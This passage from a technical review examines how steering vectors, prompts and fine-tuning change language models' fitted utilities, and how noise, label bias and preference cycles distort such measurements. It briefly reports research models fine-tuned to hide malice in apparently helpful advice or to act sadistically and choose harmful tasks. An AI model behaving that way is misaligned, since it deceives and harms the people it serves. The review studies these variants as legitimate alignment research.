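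The match with the circle cannot show what happens as steering gets stronger, because multiplying a vector by a larger number does not change its direction. With the difference-of-means method on the Qwen base model, average success on the target values peaked at a multiplier of 15 to 20 and then declined. Abootorabi and colleagues tuned each method for success on its targets, so the transfer results do not show whether side effects on other values grow in proportion to steering strength or appear suddenly near the peak.

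### Rival values that move together

Vectors for conflicting values can have almost the same effect. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. They built each vector by comparing a model's activations under a prompt to apply that framework with its activations under a neutral prompt. Another language model then scored how far the steered answers to moral dilemmas applied each framework, from 0 to 1.

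Prompting for either the Kantian or the utilitarian framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, and the gap between the two changes was 0.75 to 1. But the vectors moved both scores together. Even at the highest strength in the main experiment, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors' effects on each score differed by at most a few hundredths. At the lower strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in a fifth to more than half of the comparisons.

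Any two vectors can be split into their average, which they share, and a remainder, which has opposite signs in the two. For these vectors, the remainder was about a quarter of the total length, or 5% to 8% of the squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of asking for an ethical framework without naming one. The same procedure produced distinct vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, so it can separate opposites when their prompts have less in common.

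This result helps explain how vectors can match a circle of values and still steer imprecisely. The circle appears only after Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average vector, but steering adds the whole vector. If most of a benevolence vector represented concern for values in general, it could raise benevolence, tradition and achievement together relative to money. Tak and colleagues may have encountered something similar. In studies of people, anger reduces the assistance they allocate to welfare recipients and sadness increases it, but in Qwen3-4B the anger and sadness vectors both increased it. Tak and colleagues suggest that the anger vector may have mixed personal anger with moral outrage.

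Measuring each value separately makes such effects visible. *Model vs. User* (2026) measures the difference between two value scores during a conversation, and lists as a limitation that a change in this difference could come from one value rising, the other falling, or both. If both rose equally, the difference would not change.

### Human-like values and transitive choices

A ranking of values can be transitive without following the human-like pattern in the circle, which describes which values tend to rise and fall together. For example, a model might rank benevolence first, power second and universalism third. This would be unusual in a person but contains no contradiction.

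Steering that follows Schwartz's circle exactly can also rearrange a whole ranking without creating cycles. In the invented example below, the target is equality. Dependability is two steps from equality on the circle, following rules is five steps away, and wealth is directly opposite. Each unit of strength changes a value's utility by the cosine of its angle from the target: 1 for equality, 0.81 for dependability, 0 for following rules and −1 for wealth.

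| Strength | Equality | Dependability | Following rules | Wealth | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.5 | Wealth, rules, dependability, equality |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.7 | Dependability, rules, equality, wealth |
| 2 | 2 | 2.12 | 1 | −0.5 | Dependability, equality, rules, wealth |
| 3 | 3 | 2.93 | 1 | −1.5 | Equality, dependability, rules, wealth |

At each strength, a single set of utilities describes all the choices. But by a strength of 0.8, the three non-target values have reversed their order, giving a rank correlation of −1 with the original. Such a reversal would have been a sign of unwanted disturbance in the earlier worked example, where steering was meant to affect a single option, but the theory may predict it for a value vector. A low rank correlation therefore shows that the ranking has changed, but checking whether the new choices are coherent requires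 refitting the utilities.

The model's choices could also become cyclic while the circle still looked intact. If, at a strength of 3, the model followed the table except that it always chose wealth over equality, it would prefer equality to following rules, following rules to wealth, and wealth to equality. The tests in *Steering Geometry* could not reveal such a cycle, because each question compares an answer that expresses one value with a neutral answer, never with one that expresses a rival value. Steering could raise the average score for equality whether or not the cycle existed.

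Tests of general ability would also fail to detect the cycle. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports only a marginal drop in accuracy on unrelated tasks when moral steering vectors are strong, but a model can answer factual questions correctly and still have contradictory preferences. Detecting the cycle would require asking the model to choose between pairs of values, and Schwartz's 20 values make 190 pairs to test at each steering strength.

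## Refitting the utility model after prompts and fine-tuning

Several studies have refitted a utility model after changing a language model's preferences with prompts or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) rather than activation steering. Their results show what a refit can reveal and how noise, refusals and fixed answers can distort it.

### Telling a model what its errors cost

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make medical diagnoses as if minimising a set of costs. The models were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model read patient descriptions and judged whether the patients had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or, for crying infants, colic. In one prompt, the model stated the probability that the condition was present. In another,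 it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

The utility model has a cost for a false positive (FP), a false negative (FN) and a deferral (D). If p is the stated probability, the expected cost of each action is

diagnose: (1 − p) · FP

rule out: p · FN

defer: D

With costs of 1, 4 and 0.4, for example, expected cost is lowest when the model rules out the condition for p below 0.1, diagnoses it for p above 0.6, and defers in between. Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs with a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. In the multinomial logit model, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost/β), where β sets the amount of noise.

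Their consistency score is the share of decisions that are optimal under the fitted costs, given the stated probabilities. They measured it under the original prompt, then added a specific set of costs to the prompt, collected new decisions and fitted the costs again. They also asked the models to state their own costs, and in another condition gave each model the probability it had stated earlier. The table shows the scores averaged over the four tasks.

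| Model | Costs the model states | Fitted costs, original prompt | Refitted costs, new costs in prompt | Refitted costs, own probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 77.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 94.5% |

The refitted costs described the decisions about as well as the original ones had, with an average score of 76% compared with 73%. So changing the models' priorities with a prompt did not generally make their decisions less consistent. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. Llama's score rose from 49.5% to 88.5% on heart disease, while DeepSeek's fell from 93.4% to 74.7% on diabetes.

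A model can also score high by giving nearly the same answer every time. Under the original prompt, some models deferred almost every time on some tasks. A low fitted cost of deferral then makes deferring optimal in nearly every case, so the model scores high even though it hardly distinguishes between patients. GPT-5's score of 98.6% on diabetes, at minimal reasoning effort, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often it gave its most common answer.

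The fitted costs usually moved towards the costs in the prompt, but often by too much or too little. Yamin and colleagues measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so if the fitted ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost was 2 and the prompt specified 8, a new ratio of 4 counted as halfway. GPT-5 at high effort was the most likely to land near the target, between 80% and 120% of the way, but its ratio still moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings. At minimal effort, that figure was 25%. DeepSeek's ratio moved in the wrong direction more often than any other model's, and Llama's was the most likely to overshoot.

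### Whether the fitted costs predict the effect of a prompt

A fitted utility model is more useful if it predicts the effect of an intervention. For each set of costs in the prompts, Yamin and colleagues calculated how much the total cost of a model's decisions should fall if the model adopted those costs and kept its stated probabilities. The predicted reductions correlated with the actual ones at 0.56, and the correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the refitted costs instead of those in the prompts.

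They conclude that most of the error in the first prediction arose because models adopted the requested costs imperfectly. The second correlation supports this and shows that a change in costs can describe the new behaviour well. But the refitted costs come from the same decisions whose effect they predict, so only the first figure shows how well an experimenter could have predicted that behaviour in advance.

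Giving the models accurate probabilities also unintentionally changed how they weighed deferral against errors. If the prompt had changed only their beliefs, the old costs combined with the new probabilities should have predicted the improvement, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when Yamin and colleagues also refitted the costs. The refitted costs showed that the models now acted as if deferral had a higher cost relative to errors. A steering vector could similarly change utilities even if the experimenter meant it to change only beliefs or confidence.

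Putting costs in the prompt also changed the models' stated probabilities, most clearly for Llama. Its stated probabilities typically differed by 0.10 between repeats of the standard prompt, but by 0.22 when the prompt included costs. The main analysis used probabilities from the standard prompt. Using those from the prompts with costs instead changed Llama's ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost by a median of 0.59, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for the other models. A poor fit can therefore result from badly measured beliefs rather than incoherent preferences.

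### Noise that looks like a change in costs

The scale of the costs is arbitrary, like that of Thurstonian utilities, so Yamin and colleagues follow the usual practice of fixing β at 1 and interpreting only the ratios between costs. If a prompt halved the noise, every fitted cost would double, but the ratios would correctly stay the same.

Ratios give this protection only if the noise has the form the logit model assumes. Suppose a language model must either diagnose or rule out a condition, with a penalty of 4 for a false positive and 8 for a false negative. Under the logit model, it would diagnose 17% of patients whose probability of disease is 0.2 and 99.9% of those whose probability is 0.9. Now suppose it chooses at random, with equal probability, in 30% of cases and otherwise decides as before. The rates become 27% and 85%, and a logit model fitted to them gives penalties of about 1.8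 and 2.1. The ratio of the false-negative penalty to the false-positive penalty has dropped from 2 to 1.2, which wrongly suggests that the language model now gives much less relative weight to missed disease, although only the randomness of its choices has increased.

A bias towards one answer can also be mistaken for a preference. The deferral cost is the same for every patient, so in the logit formula it has the same effect as a constant bias against deferring. A prompt or steering vector that made the model favour the word "defer" would therefore lower the fitted deferral cost. This is another form of the label bias in the worked example, and rephrasing the question so that a different word means "defer" would help detect it.

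Another solution is to estimate the noise separately. Buchanan and Foster did this for investment portfolios by defining a portfolio's value as its expected return minus a penalty for risk. They fixed the weight on expected return at one, which set the unit of value and let them estimate both the size of the risk penalty and how sharply choices respond to differences in value. This sharpness varied widely between models, so assuming it stays constant under steering would be risky.

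*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) models behaviour in three games using one set of parameters for what a player wants, such as how much it dislikes unequal payoffs, and another for how those preferences become choices. A steering study could fit both sets at each steering strength and check which one changes. Unrelated outcomes such as kayaks and asteroid impacts have no obvious common unit like expected return. Sums of money could provide one, but only if steering did not change how much the language model values money.

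### A new ranking for each persona

Diagnosis involves only three actions, whereas Gilg and colleagues refitted rankings of thousands of tasks. They gave Gemma-3-27B six persona prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona, and fitted separate Thurstonian models to the choices of each persona and of the default assistant.

The personas' rankings differed greatly. The two most similar personas, the mathematician and a power-seeking strategist, had utilities that correlated at only 0.51. The slacker's and the evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.27. Telling the model that it was a helpful assistant gave utilities that correlated at 0.975 with those from no persona prompt. The personas differed partly because Gilg and colleagues had measured 15 persona prompts on a smaller set of tasks and chosen ones with dissimilar preferences.

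A low correlation can mean that a persona has a different ranking, or that its choices are noisy. The correlation between two sets of utilities is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities (each set's correlation with a repeat of the same measurement). If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.48. Measuring each persona twice would help distinguish these explanations. Repeating the measurement would also show whether a steered ranking that no longer resembles the original is new or just unstable.

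Some evidence suggests that the persona rankings are not just noise. Each persona's favourite and least favourite tasks fit its description. The mathematician, for example, favours mathematical problems and ranks stories last. The probe trained on the default assistant's utilities also predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two sets of utilities correlated at −0.15. A probe cannot predict pure noise, but with a correlation of only 0.24, the evil persona's utilities could still be very noisy. Held-out accuracy and cycle rates for each persona would be better evidence of coherence than either result.

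Narrower prompts produced more specific changes. Gilg and colleagues told the model that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, then offered it tasks such as a mathematical problem about cheese. They refitted the utilities under these conflicting instructions too. The change in a task's score from the probe, which reads the model's activations, correlated at 0.88 with the change in how often the model chose that task.

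### Characters trained into the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the new preferences no longer depend on a prompt. Gilg and colleagues measured utilities for the original Llama-3.1-8B and for versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to show traits such as sarcasm, remorse or impulsiveness. Each fit used 1,000 tasks. One version, trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice, had utilities that correlated at −0.14 with the original model's. Predictions from a probe trained on the original model still correlated at 0.25 with this version's utilities.

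They also fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, using 1,485 examples. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of test pairs, and its scores on general knowledge and arithmetic stayed within about one percentage point of the original model's. With a sadistic persona prompt, harmful requests were among its highest-ranked topics and mathematics ranked last.

The best probe for the sadist's utilities reached a correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.94 for the original model. Gilg and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a smaller test set and partly to refusals, which added noise to the Thurstonian fit. But the model refused only 4% of the time in the pairwise test, which seems too little to explain much of the gap unless the refusals were concentrated on particular tasks.

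A probe's accuracy depends on both how consistent the model's preferences are and how the model represents them, so the lower accuracy does not by itself show that the preferences are incoherent.

### Training towards a citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues used fine-tuning to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizen assembly. For each of 12,746 questions comparing two outcomes, Llama 3.3 70B played six American citizens, each with a profile drawn from census data and a randomly assigned political party, and each citizen voted. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the vote. The training objective also kept the model's activations on ordinary text close to their original values, to preserve its general abilities.

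On questions left out of training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open-ended questions on which it named its highest-utility outcome dropped from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues describe this share as mostly preserved, though it fell by almost a fifth. They do not report a cycle rate or the held-out accuracy of a Thurstonian model after fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the new preferences were as coherent as the old ones.

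The model's rate of agreement with the assembly does not determine how coherent its preferences are. Suppose the assembly's majorities formed a perfect ranking and the model departed from them in 9.4% of pairs. If the departures were independent, the share of cyclic triples would be 0.094 × 0.906, or 8.5%. If they were all swaps between neighbouring outcomes that left another valid ranking, there would be no cycles.

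The assembly's own votes may also be inconsistent. Different citizens voted on each question, and pooling people with different rankings can produce cycles, as in Si's example. With six votes per question, an outcome that 60% of citizens support would win an outright majority only 54% of the time. A model that copied every vote could therefore learn contradictions, while one that smoothed over them would score lower on agreement but be more coherent.

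The standard economic tests of revealed preference look for cycles in choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that no study had applied these tests to models trained with methods that relax the usual Bradley–Terry assumption.

### How close activation-steering studies have come

No known study refits a Thurstonian model, or counts preference cycles, at several activation-steering strengths. Tak and colleagues came close by fitting a utility exponent for money at different strengths of a fear vector, but one exponent cannot show whether a model ranks many options consistently. Other studies have measured choices at several strengths, but with too few overlapping comparisons to test a ranking.

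*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) measures how large a risky reward must be before a model chooses it over a safe one. Without steering, the model switched at about 125 tokens (units of reward), whereas a chooser indifferent to risk would switch just above 100. Steering towards risk lowered the switching point, and changing the steering strength moved it more smoothly than rewording a prompt did.

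An orderly change in utility would produce a smooth shift like this, but the switching point is only the middle of the choice curve. The slope shows how noisy the choices are. If the curve moved without becoming flatter, the utilities would have changed while the choices stayed equally decisive. Even a steep curve would be weak evidence of a coherent ranking, because the risky options differ only in reward size and are easy to put in order.

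Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, steered Qwen3-4B between short-term and long-term options. At layer 22, a log-odds score for the long-term option rose from 0.17 without steering to 0.68 at a strength of 20, 0.93 at 30 and 1.39 at 50. The increase was nearly linear, like the linear range in other studies, and multiplied the odds by about 3.4 in total. The model's text deteriorated at a strength of 60.

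Rios-Sialer and colleagues also estimated how steeply models discount future rewards, but only without steering. Repeating the estimate at each steering strength would show whether a single discount rate still described the choices. Each of the two presentation orders would need its own results, because a preference for one position can look like indifference between the options. When a deadline ruled out the long-term option, the unsteered model still chose it about half the time, which the researchers traced to a strong position preference.

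Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) come closest to a full refit in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They offered Gemma-2-9B two gambles, kept the one it chose, paired it with a new random gamble, and repeated this 3,000 times. If the model chooses according to a Bradley–Terry rule, the kept gambles appear in proportion to how strongly it prefers them. They used these proportions to build a steering vector, scaled it to length one, and multiplied it by values from −900 to 900. Steering moved choices towards or away from risk as intended, but they tested this on four pairs of gambles with no option in common, so the steered choices could not contain a cycle.

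Running the full procedure at every strength would give each gamble a new utility, but the result would look orderly even if the preferences were incoherent. Suppose a steered model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x, each 90% of the time. The procedure would keep the three gambles equally often, so they would appear to have equal utility. The cycle would be visible only in the order of the replacements, with x usually replacing y, y replacing z, and z replacing x.
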